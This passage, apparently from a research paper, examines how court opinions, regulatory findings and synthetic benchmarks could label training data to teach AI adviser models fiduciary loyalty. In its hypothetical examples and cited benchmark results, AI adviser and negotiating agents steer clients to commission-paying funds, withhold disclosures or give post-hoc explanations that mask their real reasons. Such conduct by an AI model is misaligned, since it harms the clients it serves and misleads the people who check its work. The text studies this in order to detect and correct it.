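A client's failure to complain is better evidence of loyalty when the client knew the relevant facts, for example because the adviser had explained a commission in writing and the client understood it. A developer could label as loyal only the decisions that informed clients didn't complain about, but that would require records of what the clients knew.

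### False alarms when breaches are rare

Training only on decisions that courts have judged, as Nay suggests, avoids these false labels. But about half of the steps in his test were negative, and breaches are presumably much rarer in ordinary practice. Suppose a classifier recognises 78 per cent of breaches and correctly clears 78 per cent of loyal decisions. This is the result of applying it to all 100,000 decisions:

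| | Breaches | Loyal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alarm | 1,560 | 21,560 |
| Classifier raises no alarm | 440 | 76,440 |

Only 1,560 of the 23,120 alarms are correct, or about 7 per cent. In a test set with equal numbers of breaches and loyal decisions, 78 per cent of alarms would be correct. The classifier still labels 78 per cent of all decisions correctly, but there are now 49 loyal decisions for each breach. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to label about 98.4 per cent of loyal decisions as loyal.

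Nay reported only overall accuracy, so his best model may have been better at recognising breaches than loyal conduct, or the reverse. If it correctly identified 90 per cent of breaches and 66 per cent of loyal decisions, about 5 per cent of the decisions it flagged would be actual breaches. With those rates swapped, the figure would be 12 per cent. The model's more confident answers were 81 per cent accurate, so using only those would not have helped much.

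Alarms that are right 7 per cent of the time can still be useful, because a reviewer who checked only the flagged files would find a breach in about one in 15, compared with one in 50 if they chose files at random. But the alarms are wrong too often to be treated as findings of disloyalty, and deleting every flagged example from a training set would remove about 14 loyal examples for each disloyal one.

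The base rate matters less if the classifier is a grader in reinforcement learning, because training compares loyal and disloyal answers to similar questions. The effect of a sanction then depends on the difference between the rates at which the grader penalises disloyal and loyal answers, here 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. A sanction of 1.8 would just outweigh a gain of 1 from disloyalty, but loyal answers would lose about 0.4 on average, which again creates an incentive to turn clients away.

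The penalties also become less accurate as the model improves. When the adviser model recommends the commission fund without disclosure in 60 per cent of conversations, 84 per cent of the alarms are correct. Once training has reduced that rate to 2 per cent, only 7 per cent of the alarms are correct, so nearly all the penalties fall on loyal advice.

The 78 per cent figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary decisions. If close cases are more likely to reach a judge, a test made from opinions is harder than everyday practice, and a classifier could plausibly clear far more than 78 per cent of routine loyal decisions. Later models are also much better. But everyday records lack the telltale wording that may have helped Nay's models. A developer can find out which effect is larger only by testing the classifier on ordinary decisions with reliable labels that must come from outside the courts.

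### Examples from outside the courts

Financial regulators can examine an adviser's records without waiting for a client to complain, so they can find breaches that no client noticed. But they tend to choose firms they consider risky, and they keep many of their findings confidential. They may also record that a firm had no procedure for disclosing commissions, but not decide whether a particular client received disloyal advice.

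Random examinations would be more useful for training. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would contain about 20 breaches, more than the 15 that courts found among all 100,000. The examiners would still miss any commission that left no trace in the records.

Professional guidance covers ordinary situations that nobody would litigate, such as how to explain a fee to a new client. It often includes worked examples, and *Closing the Loop* draws its tests from worked examples and legal commentary. But guidance describes cases in which the reader already knows the important facts. It doesn't show how often advisers follow it, and a professional body may be more lenient towards its members than a court would be.

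Records of fiduciaries at work would provide far more examples than court opinions, including the loyal conduct that opinions lack. Nay suggests learning from company directors and investment advisers, whose behaviour is well documented and who often decide with help from people who know the law. But these records have no labels, and a model that imitated all the advisers in the example would commit breaches about 2 per cent of the time. Removing the 15 decisions that courts condemned would barely lower that rate. The adviser who hid a commission is also unlikely to have recorded his reasons honestly, so his file might look like an example of careful advice.

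Synthetic cases solve the labelling problem because their author knows all the facts. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) created 252 situations in which an AI agent negotiates for someone, and combined each with seven tactics the other side might use, making 1,764 scenarios. Software checks the logs for breaches of five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to the agent's actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. An agent fails, for example, if it reveals the worst terms its principal would accept.

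The results also show that an outcome can reveal little about loyalty. The 17 models Liu tested succeeded without breaching the main duties in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios. Simple rule-based programs did so in 92 per cent, so the scenarios were not impossible. Models that made more deals generally also did better on the duties, but 48 per cent of all agreements involved at least one breach. A principal who saw only the signed agreement might still have been satisfied.

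Liu used these checks to measure models, but a developer could use them as rewards. The checks' main limitation is that they cover only breaches that software can find in a log. A program can detect that an agent gave away a price, but it would have more trouble judging whether a vague remark about "standard charges" was enough to inform a retired client about a $5,000 commission. Synthetic cases also cannot show how common breaches are in practice, because the author decides how many to include.

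The most direct solution would be to have legal experts label a random sample of real decisions from the full files. This would measure the base rate of breaches and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary conduct. But if 2 per cent of decisions are breaches, the experts would have to read 10,000 files to find about 200 breaches. They would also disagree about some of the files, with no court ruling to settle who was right.

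## What courts establish as fact before they impose liability

Experts who label an adviser's file see only the file. A court can also make the adviser hand over his emails and answer questions under oath, then decide whether to believe him. Judges write opinions at most stages of this process, which often takes several years. An early opinion can describe a breach in detail before anyone has proved that it happened.

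### From accusation to finding

Suppose the retired client sues a human adviser over the hidden commission. The client files a complaint, which sets out what the adviser allegedly did and why it was unlawful. The adviser can respond with a motion to dismiss. In a US federal court, the judge then assumes that the client's factual allegations are true, without requiring proof, and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim.

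Judges require little at this stage partly because the fiduciary usually holds the evidence. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *Sacerdote v. New York University* (2021) that employees suing over a pension plan generally lack inside information until discovery, the next stage, so they can rely on circumstantial facts, for instance that a cheaper version of the same fund was available.

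In discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The client might learn that the adviser had compared the two funds a week before he recommended the expensive one. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022), a law firm's survey, describes a pension suit in which the parties produced more than 30,000 documents and litigated for over three years before settling for $10.5 million. If discovery leaves no real dispute about the important facts, the judge can grant summary judgment, which decides the case without a trial.

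At trial, witnesses give evidence and the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. If the adviser testifies that he mentioned the commission on the phone, the client's lawyer can ask why his notes of the call leave it out. The judge or jury then decides what happened. A judge sitting without a jury writes down the findings and reasons, whereas a jury usually gives only its verdict. An appeal court can correct mistakes of law, but it mostly accepts the trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe.

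The person suing normally has to show that their version is more likely than not to be true. A judge who thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that an adviser hid a commission therefore has to rule for the adviser, and so does a judge who is certain that the adviser disclosed it. Both cases would have the label "no breach" in a dataset.

### The M&T Bank labels

Nay's printed example, about the retirement plan of M&T Bank's employees, comes from the earliest of these stages. Its wording closely matches a 2018 ruling on a motion to dismiss in *In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, from the US District Court for the Western District of New York. ERISA, the US statute on workplace pensions, requires a plan's fiduciaries to be loyal and prudent. The employees alleged that their plan offered expensive, poorly performing funds run by the bank's own group, so that the group could earn fees.

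The judge took his account of the facts from the complaint, as he explained in a footnote. He also dismissed the claims that the bank had breached fiduciary duties, because a committee ran the plan and the bank was not a fiduciary of it. The employees' only argument that the bank was a fiduciary was that it was responsible for the committee, whose members the bank's directors appointed and removed. Federal courts in New York do not accept that argument under ERISA.

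Five of the six labels that Nay printed are nevertheless negative for the bank.

| Action in Nay's example | Label for the bank | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| The bank appointed or removed members of the committee | Unsure | This did not make the bank a fiduciary |
| It added six expensive, poorly performing funds in 2011 | Negative | The claim continues against the committee |
| It left employees in costlier mutual funds with identical management | Negative | The claim continues against the committee |
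| It failed to review the trustees' performance | Negative | The claim fails against the bank but continues against its directors |
| It chose its own mutual funds over cheaper collective trusts | Negative | The claim continues against the committee |
| It failed to monitor the plan's investments | Negative | The claim continues against the committee |

The label "unsure" for the appointments is defensible, since the judge did not assess whether the bank had appointed good people. The fourth label is plainly wrong for the bank. In that step, the language model kept the words "Plaintiffs allege" in its description of the situation but stated the failure as fact. In the third step, it also combined two allegations. The situation comes from the allegation that the plan failed to obtain the cheapest class of shares in a fund, while the action comes from the allegation that the plan should have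 used collective trusts, a different kind of pooled investment.

One claim may have survived against the bank. The employees accused all the defendants of involvement in improper dealings between the plan and connected companies, and the judge let that claim continue without excluding the bank. But Castro-Pagan (2018), in *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments*, reported that the bank no longer had to defend the suit. Whether or not the bank was still a defendant, the judge had not found any wrongdoing. He wrote that discovery might well reveal prudent reasons for choosing the more expensive shares.

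No court decided whether M&T Bank had breached its fiduciary duty. The parties announced a settlement in December 2019, and Bloomberg Law (2020) reported that a judge gave it final approval on 3 September 2020, more than two years before Nay's paper. PLANSPONSOR's *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle Self-Dealing Suit* reported that the bank or its insurers would pay $20.85 million and that an independent consultant would review the bank's own funds. The reported terms include no finding of breach.

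A payment of that size suggests the defendants saw a real risk of losing, but it doesn't show which allegation worried them. The bank or its insurers paid it, even though the judge had dismissed the fiduciary claims against the bank. Inferring the wrongdoer from the payment would repeat the mistake in Nay's labels.

The more often judges let weak claims proceed, the less a claim's survival reveals about whether there was a breach. Castro-Pagan reported that judges had mostly allowed suits over companies' in-house funds to proceed. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the committees facing such suits had committed a breach, and that judges allowed 90 per cent of the claims against those committees and 70 per cent of the claims against the rest. Only 56 per cent of the surviving claims would then concern a breach, so a dataset that labelled every surviving claim a negative example would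 be wrong about the other 44 per cent.

A model trained on such labels would learn to avoid whatever people accuse fiduciaries of, which may often be sensible. But the M&T defendants argued that the more expensive shares were easier to sell quickly. If they were right, some clients would be better off with those shares, and a model that never recommended them would serve those clients badly.

### Why the fiduciary often has to prove consent

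Suppose the adviser says he explained the commission on the phone, the client says he didn't, and there is no other evidence. The client loses if the client has to prove that the adviser concealed it, but wins if the adviser has to prove that he disclosed it. The same conversation therefore gets a different label depending on who has the burden of proof.

Courts often require a fiduciary who has dealt with the principal's property for his own benefit to prove, depending on the relationship, either that the deal was fair or that the principal gave informed consent. Otherwise the principal would have to prove that the fiduciary never disclosed something, whereas the fiduciary chose to enter the conflict and could have put his disclosure in writing. If doubt counts against him, he has a reason to keep that record.

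The Second Circuit's broader reason is that trustees have better, and often unique, access to information about the trust. It takes this reason from the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law.

The M&T case shows how the burden of proof can shift in a pension dispute. ERISA restricts dealings between a plan and companies connected with it, but an exemption allows a fund company's own plan to buy its funds on the terms other investors get. The defendants relied on this exemption, so they had to prove it applied. The employees alleged that the bank's funds usually rebated part of their management fees to other plans but not to this one. The defendants replied that an employer could make up for this through its contributions to employees' accounts. The judge could not tell from the complaint that the exemption applied, so he let the claim proceed.

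The settlement later required any of the bank's funds that stayed in the plan to pay it the same rebates they paid to other plans. A defendant may agree to pay a rebate simply because it costs less than a trial, so the settlement does not prove that the employees were right.

Placing the burden of proof on the fiduciary makes sense in a lawsuit, where one side has to lose, but it can mislead a model that treats the outcome as a fact about what happened. An adviser who disclosed everything on the phone but kept no notes may lose, and a model trained on that outcome would learn that his disclosure was a breach. A careful adviser would learn from the case to keep written records. To learn the same thing, a model needs information about who had to prove what.

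### The New York University trial

The New York University (NYU) case was the first to reach trial among suits against more than 16 universities over the fees and investments in their pension plans, according to Nadel and Reynolds in *Victory for NYU After First Trial in the 401(k) Fee Cases*. The employees argued, among other things, that the university's pension committee had kept two poorly performing funds for too long and had used too many record-keepers, the companies that administer employees' accounts.

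The trial was held without a jury over eight days in April 2018. Witnesses gave their main evidence in writing and then answered questions in court. Judge Katherine Forrest found no breach, although she found it "troubling" how little involvement and seriousness several committee members had shown. When asked who administered the plan, one senior member said that she did not review the plan documents because she had staff for that.

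Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Recent NYU ERISA Decision and Best Practices for ERISA Fiduciaries* (2018), a law firm's summary, explains what persuaded the judge. The committee had met with a professional adviser every quarter to review the funds and had invited companies to compete for the record-keeping work. Some members relied too heavily on the adviser, but others knew enough to make up for it.

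The judge's finding of no breach concerned the committee as a whole. She had refused to let the employees add its members as defendants. If a language model turned this opinion into steps, it could easily pair "did not review the plan documents" with "no breach", and an AI system trained on that example might wrongly learn that a fiduciary need not read the documents.

In August 2021, the Second Circuit held that she had applied the wrong procedural rule in refusing. If the two members she criticised most had been defendants, she would have had to decide whether each had personally breached a duty. The appeal judges thought it "hardly inevitable" that she would have cleared them. They agreed that the committee had not breached its duty on the claims that went to trial.

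The dispute over record-keepers depended on whom the judge believed. The employees said that using a single record-keeper could have reduced fees. Committee members replied that the university was replacing its payroll and personnel computer systems, and that changing record-keepers at the same time would have risked serious errors. The employees pointed out that the committee's minutes did not mention this problem. Forrest believed the witnesses anyway, and the Second Circuit accepted her view. A grader that had only the minutes might reasonably have sided with the employees.

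The appeal also revived a claim that had never gone to trial. As in the M&T case, the employees complained that the plan held expensive retail shares, here in 63 funds that also offered cheaper shares to large investors. Forrest had dismissed this claim in 2017, first because retail shares might be easier to sell, and then because the employees had not shown that these shares tainted the whole range of investments. The Second Circuit held that neither reason justified dismissing the claim before anyone had examined the evidence.

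A method like Nay's might therefore have labelled the same purchases positive in 2017 and negative in 2021, although no court had yet decided whether they were prudent. The case went back to the trial court, where a judge ordered the employees in August 2023 to file a new version of their complaint, according to the docket on Justia (2023).

### Motive and what would have happened otherwise

The same action can be loyal or disloyal depending on the reason for it. In the fifth step of Nay's example, the bank offers its own mutual funds although cheaper collective trusts are available. The people choosing the funds are disloyal if they want to earn fees for the group, but the choice may be prudent if they compared the two and preferred mutual funds because those have to publish more information. The M&T defendants argued that mutual funds had this advantage.

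Fiduciaries rarely admit to a bad motive, so courts have to infer it. They look at who profited, whether the fiduciary departed from his usual practice, and whether the reasons he gives in court match what he wrote at the time. Cross-examination helps because an invented reason often fails to explain some detail.

Motive matters less under the strict rule against unauthorised profits. The fiduciaries in *Boardman* were honest but lost because they did not have fully informed consent. Consent is also hard to reduce to a label. The M&T employees received documents in January 2013 that disclosed the in-house funds' costs, performance and connection with the bank. The defendants argued that the employees had therefore known of the alleged breach for more than three years and sued too late. The judge rejected this argument because the documents did not compare the funds with similar ones outside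 the plan.

He was applying a time limit and did not have to decide whether anybody had consented. But a client who hears about the $5,000 commission but not the cheaper fund is in much the same position. The adviser could truthfully record that he had disclosed the commission even though the client still lacked a material fact.

To award damages, a court also has to decide what would have happened without the breach. The Second Circuit measures the loss by comparing what the plan earned with what it would have earned had the money been available for other purposes. Under its rule, the employees must first prove a breach and a loss to the plan. The fiduciary then has to prove that something else caused some or all of the loss.

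In the court's example, employees prove that paying $100 for a service was imprudent and that $10 would have been prudent. They do not have to show that every price in between would also have been imprudent. The loss is $40 if the fiduciary proves that $60 would have been acceptable, and $90 if he proves nothing. A developer who used these sums as penalties would punish the same payment more than twice as severely in the second case, because the fiduciary had proved nothing in court.

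### Better labels and fewer cases

Much of this information is in the opinions, so a developer can have a language model extract it. For each step, the model could record the stage of the case, who had to prove what, whether the court was describing an allegation or a finding, and anything the court decided about motive, consent and the alternatives. The stage is usually easy to find because judges state early in the opinion which motion they are deciding. Nay's paralegals were also going to correct the data by hand, and someone comparing the six M&T labels with the ruling would probably notice the problem within minutes.

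Opinions on motions to dismiss can still be useful if the developer labels them accurately. When the M&T judge allowed the claim about expensive shares to proceed, he was in effect saying that buying them could plausibly be a breach if they offered no extra benefit. The label would have to keep that condition and say "plausible claim" instead of "breach".

As examples of actual breaches, the developer could keep only findings made after a trial and facts that neither side disputed. Nay does not report how many of his 500 or so opinions would qualify. Pension cases suggest that the share would be small. Bloomberg Law's report on the M&T settlement lists five similar settlements, worth between $21.9 million and $39.5 million each. A case may settle even after a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Pentegra's $48.5 Million Class Settlement Gets Final Approval* (2025) describes a pension suit in which employees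 won what it calls a rare jury verdict in April 2025 and settled later that year. A jury verdict would also give a developer less information than a judge's written findings.

Suppose 5 per cent of Nay's opinions, or 25, contained findings after a trial. At seven steps each, they would produce about 175 labels. If a model got 78 per cent of those right, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 for 3,500 labels. The true margins would be wider, because steps from the same case are not independent. With 175 labels, a developer could not reliably distinguish Nay's best model, which was right 78 per cent of the time, from the second best, which was right 73 per cent of the time.

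A larger collection would ease the shortage. Five per cent of the 18,000 opinions that Nay started with would be 900. Many would mention fiduciaries only in passing, but a developer could also go back further than five years. State courts that try trust and company disputes without a jury would be a good source, because their judges have to explain what they found. A few hundred carefully labelled cases might be enough to test a model, even if too few to train one from scratch.

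More detailed labels cannot give the developer evidence that the judge left out of the written decision. A judge who disbelieves a witness may mention two contradictions and omit ten others, or may have been influenced by how the witness behaved under questioning.

### What an AI agent's logs can add

When an AI agent gives the advice, there may be much less to dispute, because the company can keep the whole conversation, the agent's instructions and a list of the funds it looked up. Nobody then has to choose between two people's memories of a phone call. If the agent never mentioned the commission, anyone who reads the transcript can see that without waiting for a lawsuit.

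A developer can also investigate something like motive by running the model again, and may have better evidence on this question than a judge. Suppose the model's instructions state that one fund pays a commission. The developer could ask the model the client's questions 1,000 times with that sentence and 1,000 times without it. If the model recommends the fund 700 times with the sentence and 200 times without it, the commission evidently influences its advice. If the figures are 700 and 690, something else probably explains the recommendation.

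The test works only if the commission influences the model through its instructions. If the developer rewarded the model for sales during training, the model could favour the commission fund even if its instructions do not mention money, and deleting the sentence would make little difference to its advice. To find the cause, the developer would have to examine the training data or compare the model with one trained without rewards for sales.

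Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for cross-examination. A lawyer can catch a human witness contradicting what he remembers, but a model questioned afterwards usually has only the transcript, and it produces a new explanation that may not match what determined its original answer. Reasoning it wrote before answering is better evidence, but that may also be incomplete or misleading.

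A detailed record can also look more persuasive than it should. In the NYU appeal, the dissenting judge relied heavily on minutes from January 2011 in which the committee discussed retail shares. The majority replied that the minutes were vague, that no witness had explained them, and that a fiduciary can follow a deliberative process badly or in bad faith. Similarly, an adviser model might list the advantages of three funds in every conversation and always choose the one with the commission. A grader that read a single log could mistake this for careful advice. Comparing a thousand logs would give it a better chance of noticing the pattern.

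Some of the relevant facts will never be in the conversation. The transcript may contain a clear statement about the commission, but it cannot show whether the client read or understood it. The client may not have mentioned a debt that made the investment unsuitable. Payments between the fund and the brokerage will be in the companies' accounts, and evidence of what the engineers knew will be in their emails. A court can order the companies to produce these records and penalise them for destroying evidence, whereas a grader has only what the developer gives it.

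The developer could gather more evidence by connecting each conversation to the commission records and the prices of comparable funds, and by asking a sample of clients what they had understood. This would reproduce part of discovery without a lawsuit, and it could cover clients who never suspected anything. But the developer would be investigating its own product, and no opposing lawyer would ask for documents it had left out.

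## How judges give an open-ended duty its content after the event

Even when both sides agree on the facts, a judge still has to decide whether those facts amount to disloyalty. Suppose the transcript shows that the adviser model told the retired client "we may receive payments from some providers" and said nothing more about the $5,000. The judge would then have to decide whether the duty of loyalty required a fuller disclosure in that situation, and perhaps no court has decided that before.

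### Rules and standards

Legislators could remove the doubt with a rule, such as one requiring advisers to state every commission in dollars before the client buys. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

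Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them later. Suppose a good rule on commissions would cost $200,000 to write and save each adviser $450 in legal advice. The rule would pay for itself once 445 advisers had used it. For an arrangement that only ten advisers will use, it makes more sense to rely on the general duty and let a court settle any dispute.

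An AI developer has good reason to work out detailed answers in advance, because a model can use each one in a million conversations. But Kaplow separates when a law is given its content from how detailed it is, and a trained model resembles a very detailed rule. Although it may have learned from thousands of past applications of a standard, its weights fix how it will respond to a client's facts before the client types them.

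The duty can cover conduct that no court has yet considered. If an adviser invents a new kind of payment tomorrow, a court may hold him liable for it next year. Sitkoff explains that accumulated decisions make fiduciary law more predictable, but a dataset that ends in December contains only the schemes that courts had dealt with by then.

Rules that look fixed also leave room for interpretation. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets for the same driving data. Two developers who each turned the duty of loyalty into a list of rules could likewise end up with different models.

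### What courts expect and what they enforce

Judges sometimes enforce less than a duty requires. *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (Eisenberg, 1993) examined how and why this happens in corporate law. The standard of conduct describes what directors should do, and the standard of review is the test a court uses to decide whether they did it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which decides many major American company disputes, used the same distinction in *In re Trados* (2013). The judge wrote that the standard of review is more forgiving than the standard of conduct in every situation.

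The business judgment rule is the most lenient test. An article from the State Bar of Michigan explains that directors can rely on it if they acted in good faith, informed themselves and had no personal interest in the transaction. The court then generally steps in only if the decision had no rational business purpose, and does not ask whether it would have made the same decision. The article traces the idea to an English case of 1742.

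One reason for this restraint is that directors know more about their business than a judge can learn at a trial. A commentary on Open Casebook acknowledges that the restraint leaves some bad acts unpunished. Others defend the gap between the two standards, arguing that it guides directors without exposing them to ruinous liability. Velasco, in *The Role of Aspiration in Corporate Fiduciary Duties*, worries that people who look only at whether directors are held liable will stop taking the standard of conduct seriously.

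A model trained on case outcomes learns only from whether the court held the director liable. If a developer labels a director's conduct loyal and careful whenever the court finds no liability, the model will learn how disloyal or careless directors can be without being held liable.

*The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) disputes Eisenberg's account, attributing an "error" to him and calling the divergence he describes "ostensible". But it also says that much of Delaware's law for directors concerns standards of review rather than fiduciary duties. A developer who collected Delaware opinions would therefore get more text about when courts should intervene than about how a loyal director behaves.

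Company law is also a lenient branch of fiduciary law. Sitkoff explains that trust law is generally stricter because the beneficiaries of a family trust often cannot leave, whereas a shareholder in a public company can sell their shares. The retired client can leave more easily than a beneficiary, but depends on the adviser much more than a typical shareholder depends on a director. A dataset that mixed trust and company cases without labelling them could teach an adviser model the wrong level of strictness.

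### One board decision under two tests

Suppose a company with seven directors receives an offer of $50 million for one of its subsidiaries. The board reads a valuation by the company's finance department, discusses the offer for an afternoon and accepts it without approaching any other buyer. An expert later estimates that the subsidiary was worth $57 million.

If no director has an interest in the buyer, the business judgment rule applies. The board had a valuation and a plausible reason to sell, so a shareholder who sues will probably lose.

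Now suppose that four of the seven directors own shares in the buyer. The court will then normally apply the entire fairness test, which requires the directors to prove that both the dealing and the price were fair. They would struggle to prove this, because they negotiated with a company they partly owned, looked for no other buyer and accepted $7 million less than the expert's figure.

| | No director has an interest in the buyer | Four of seven directors own shares in the buyer |
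|---|---|---|
| Test | Business judgment rule | Entire fairness |
| Probable label | Not liable | Liable |
| What the board should have done | Look for other buyers | Look for other buyers and let the disinterested directors negotiate |

The meeting, the documents and the price are identical, but the labels are opposite. A developer can partly solve this by recording who owned what, since the conflict of interest is a real difference between the cases. But the label in the middle column would still be misleading. If a board asked the model whether to accept the first offer it received, the model could correctly answer that a court would probably not hold the board liable, but it would be wrong to call this a good way to sell a subsidiary.

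Courts also apply an intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, in recurring situations where directors may have a conflict, such as the sale of a whole company. Directors can change which test applies by taking precautions, for instance by setting up an independent committee or making the deal conditional on a vote of disinterested shareholders.

### A bad process and a fair price

A court can also apply the entire fairness standard and find no liability. In 2005 the board of Trados, a translation software company, agreed to sell it to a rival, SDL. After the managers' bonuses, about $52.2 million went to the preferred shareholders, who had a right to be paid first, and the ordinary shareholders received nothing. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (2013), the shareholder who sued argued that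 six of the seven directors had a conflict. Two were managers who gained from the sale, and four were aligned with the preferred shareholders.

The court applied the entire fairness test, which considers both process and price. Wimberly (2014), in *Venture Capital and Private Equity and the "Entire Fairness" Test*, explains that the directors had not followed a fair process, but the judge found no breach because the ordinary shares "had no economic value before the Merger", so zero was a fair price for them.

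Shearman & Sterling's *In re Trados Directors Dodge a Bullet* (2013) compares the Trados ruling with the litigation over Michael Ovitz, who left Disney after 14 months as president with a payment of about $130 million. In both cases judges described the board's failings in detail and then found for the directors. A labeller who read only the end of either opinion would record approval of conduct the judge had criticised at length.

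The *Trados* opinion contains an even clearer example. Before the sale closed, the company held back about $2 million of software deliveries so that SDL would receive the revenue, and customers complained about the delay. The judge wrote that it was "quite clear that revenue manipulation occurred". But an earlier judge had dismissed the claims about it because the shareholder had not adequately explained in the complaint how the executives had benefited. It later emerged that the chief executive had taken about $700,000 of his payout in SDL shares and sold them for about $900,000. The shareholder did not try to revive the claims, so the court never imposed liability for the manipulation.

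A developer could use opinions like this one if each step had two labels, one for the judge's view of the conduct and one for the legal result. The delayed deliveries would be labelled "criticised" and "not liable". Nay's category of legal reward, the court's assessment of an action, could include the first label, but a language model extracting that label has to distinguish what the judge disapproved of from what the judge ordered.

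### Careful decisions that turn out badly

The duty of care concerns how a fiduciary decides. An adviser who studies the client's needs and spreads the money across several funds has acted prudently, even if the market then falls and the client loses a quarter of it. Putting everything into a single company on a friend's tip is careless, and doubling the client's money doesn't change that.

The best-known American example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for nearly 50 per cent more than its market price after a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent despite the premium. A year later, the Delaware legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have done so. Where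 such a clause applies, a shareholder who proves only carelessness recovers no damages from the directors. This is another reason why directors can act poorly without being liable.

Cases like *Van Gorkom* are unusual because a client who has made money seldom sues. Courts therefore see both prudent and careless decisions that ended badly, but very few careless ones that ended well. A grader that scored the advisers by their returns would make the opposite mistake by rewarding the tip.

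Judges are supposed to assess a decision by what the fiduciary could have known at the time, but people find this difficult. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave readers a short account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, based on that account. Some readers did not know how the war had ended. Others had first been told that one of the four outcomes was the true one, and each group was told a different outcome.

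Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. Readers who did not know the outcome gave a Gurkha victory about 21 per cent, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it about 38 per cent. When Fischhoff asked readers in another experiment to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still could not fully ignore it.

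Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied this to liability in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group decided in advance, as if at a public hearing. Another group saw similar evidence as if at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a neighbour's property. Both groups were to judge the precaution worth taking if a flood was more than 10 per cent likely.

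Of the participants asked in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution, while 57 per cent of those asked after the flood thought it had been negligent not to. A judge's instruction warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference. The participants were not judges, but Rachlinski and two colleagues later found hindsight bias in judges too.

If court decisions followed the same pattern, 100 cases like this would produce 57 negative labels, compared with 24 if the cases were judged without knowledge of the flood. More than half of the negative labels would therefore be there only because the flood happened. An adviser model trained on them would become too cautious, perhaps recommending cash to clients who need their savings to grow. Hindsight affects duties of loyalty less, since a commission is hidden whether or not the fund does well, although a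 judge may be quicker to call the commission material if the fund has collapsed.

The business judgment rule limits the effect of hindsight by keeping judges from reviewing whether a decision was wise, the question most vulnerable to it. An AI developer has the simpler option of having experts label the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without showing them anything that happened afterwards, including the outcome of any simulation. A court can seldom withhold the outcome, because the loss is the reason for the lawsuit.

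### When the law changes after the label

Delaware changed its law on deals with controlling shareholders twice in less than a year. A controlling shareholder has enough power to dominate a company and may influence both sides of such a deal, which makes the deal risky for everyone else. In April 2024, in a case about Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that these deals qualified for the business judgment rule only if both independent directors and the other shareholders approved them. Otherwise, the entire fairness test applied.

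The legislature then passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed on 25 March 2025. According to Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21*, a law firm's summary, it overturned several precedents and responded to complaints that Delaware had become too friendly to people who sue companies. Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, welcomes it as a correction of the *Match* decision. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by either informed independent directors or the unaffiliated shareholders is now enough, but a controller taking the company private still needs both.

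SB 21 also covers deals made before it was enacted. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that the only exception is for proceedings completed or pending on or before 17 February 2025. For example, suppose a company bought a warehouse from its controlling shareholder in June 2024, probably for too high a price. A properly informed committee of independent directors approved the purchase, but the other shareholders did not vote on it. If a shareholder sued in January 2025, the court would apply the entire fairness test, and the defendants could well lose. If the shareholder sued in May instead, the committee's approval would protect the defendants.

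The purchase and its date are the same in both lawsuits. A developer who recorded everything about the deal but not the date of the lawsuit could not tell which label was right.

The new labels were uncertain for almost a year. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, challenged a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder and argued that SB 21 was unconstitutional. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court rejected both of his arguments on 27 February 2026, holding that SB 21 did not unlawfully remove the Court of Chancery's powers and that the legislature could eliminate claims that had already arisen.

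That settles whether SB 21 is valid, but not everything it means. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)*, argue that its wording does neither what its supporters hoped nor what its opponents feared. Mirvis disagrees with their reading, so expert lawyers are divided over how far the old decisions still apply. SB 21 also created a statutory definition of a controlling shareholder, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). A judge could previously have treated someone with a quarter of the votes as controlling, but that person now generally does not count.

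Courts can cause similar confusion without legislative action. In *Coster v. UIP*, the Delaware Supreme Court announced a new standard of review and then seemingly retracted it, according to Stein in the *Washington University Law Review*.

To keep such a dataset usable, a developer would have to store the facts separately from the law the court applied, and record the dates of the events and the lawsuit. The developer could then relabel the affected cases when the law changed. A model already trained on the old labels is harder to correct. Supplying the new statute with each question, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean law, may help, but the model might still give too much weight to hundreds of older opinions.

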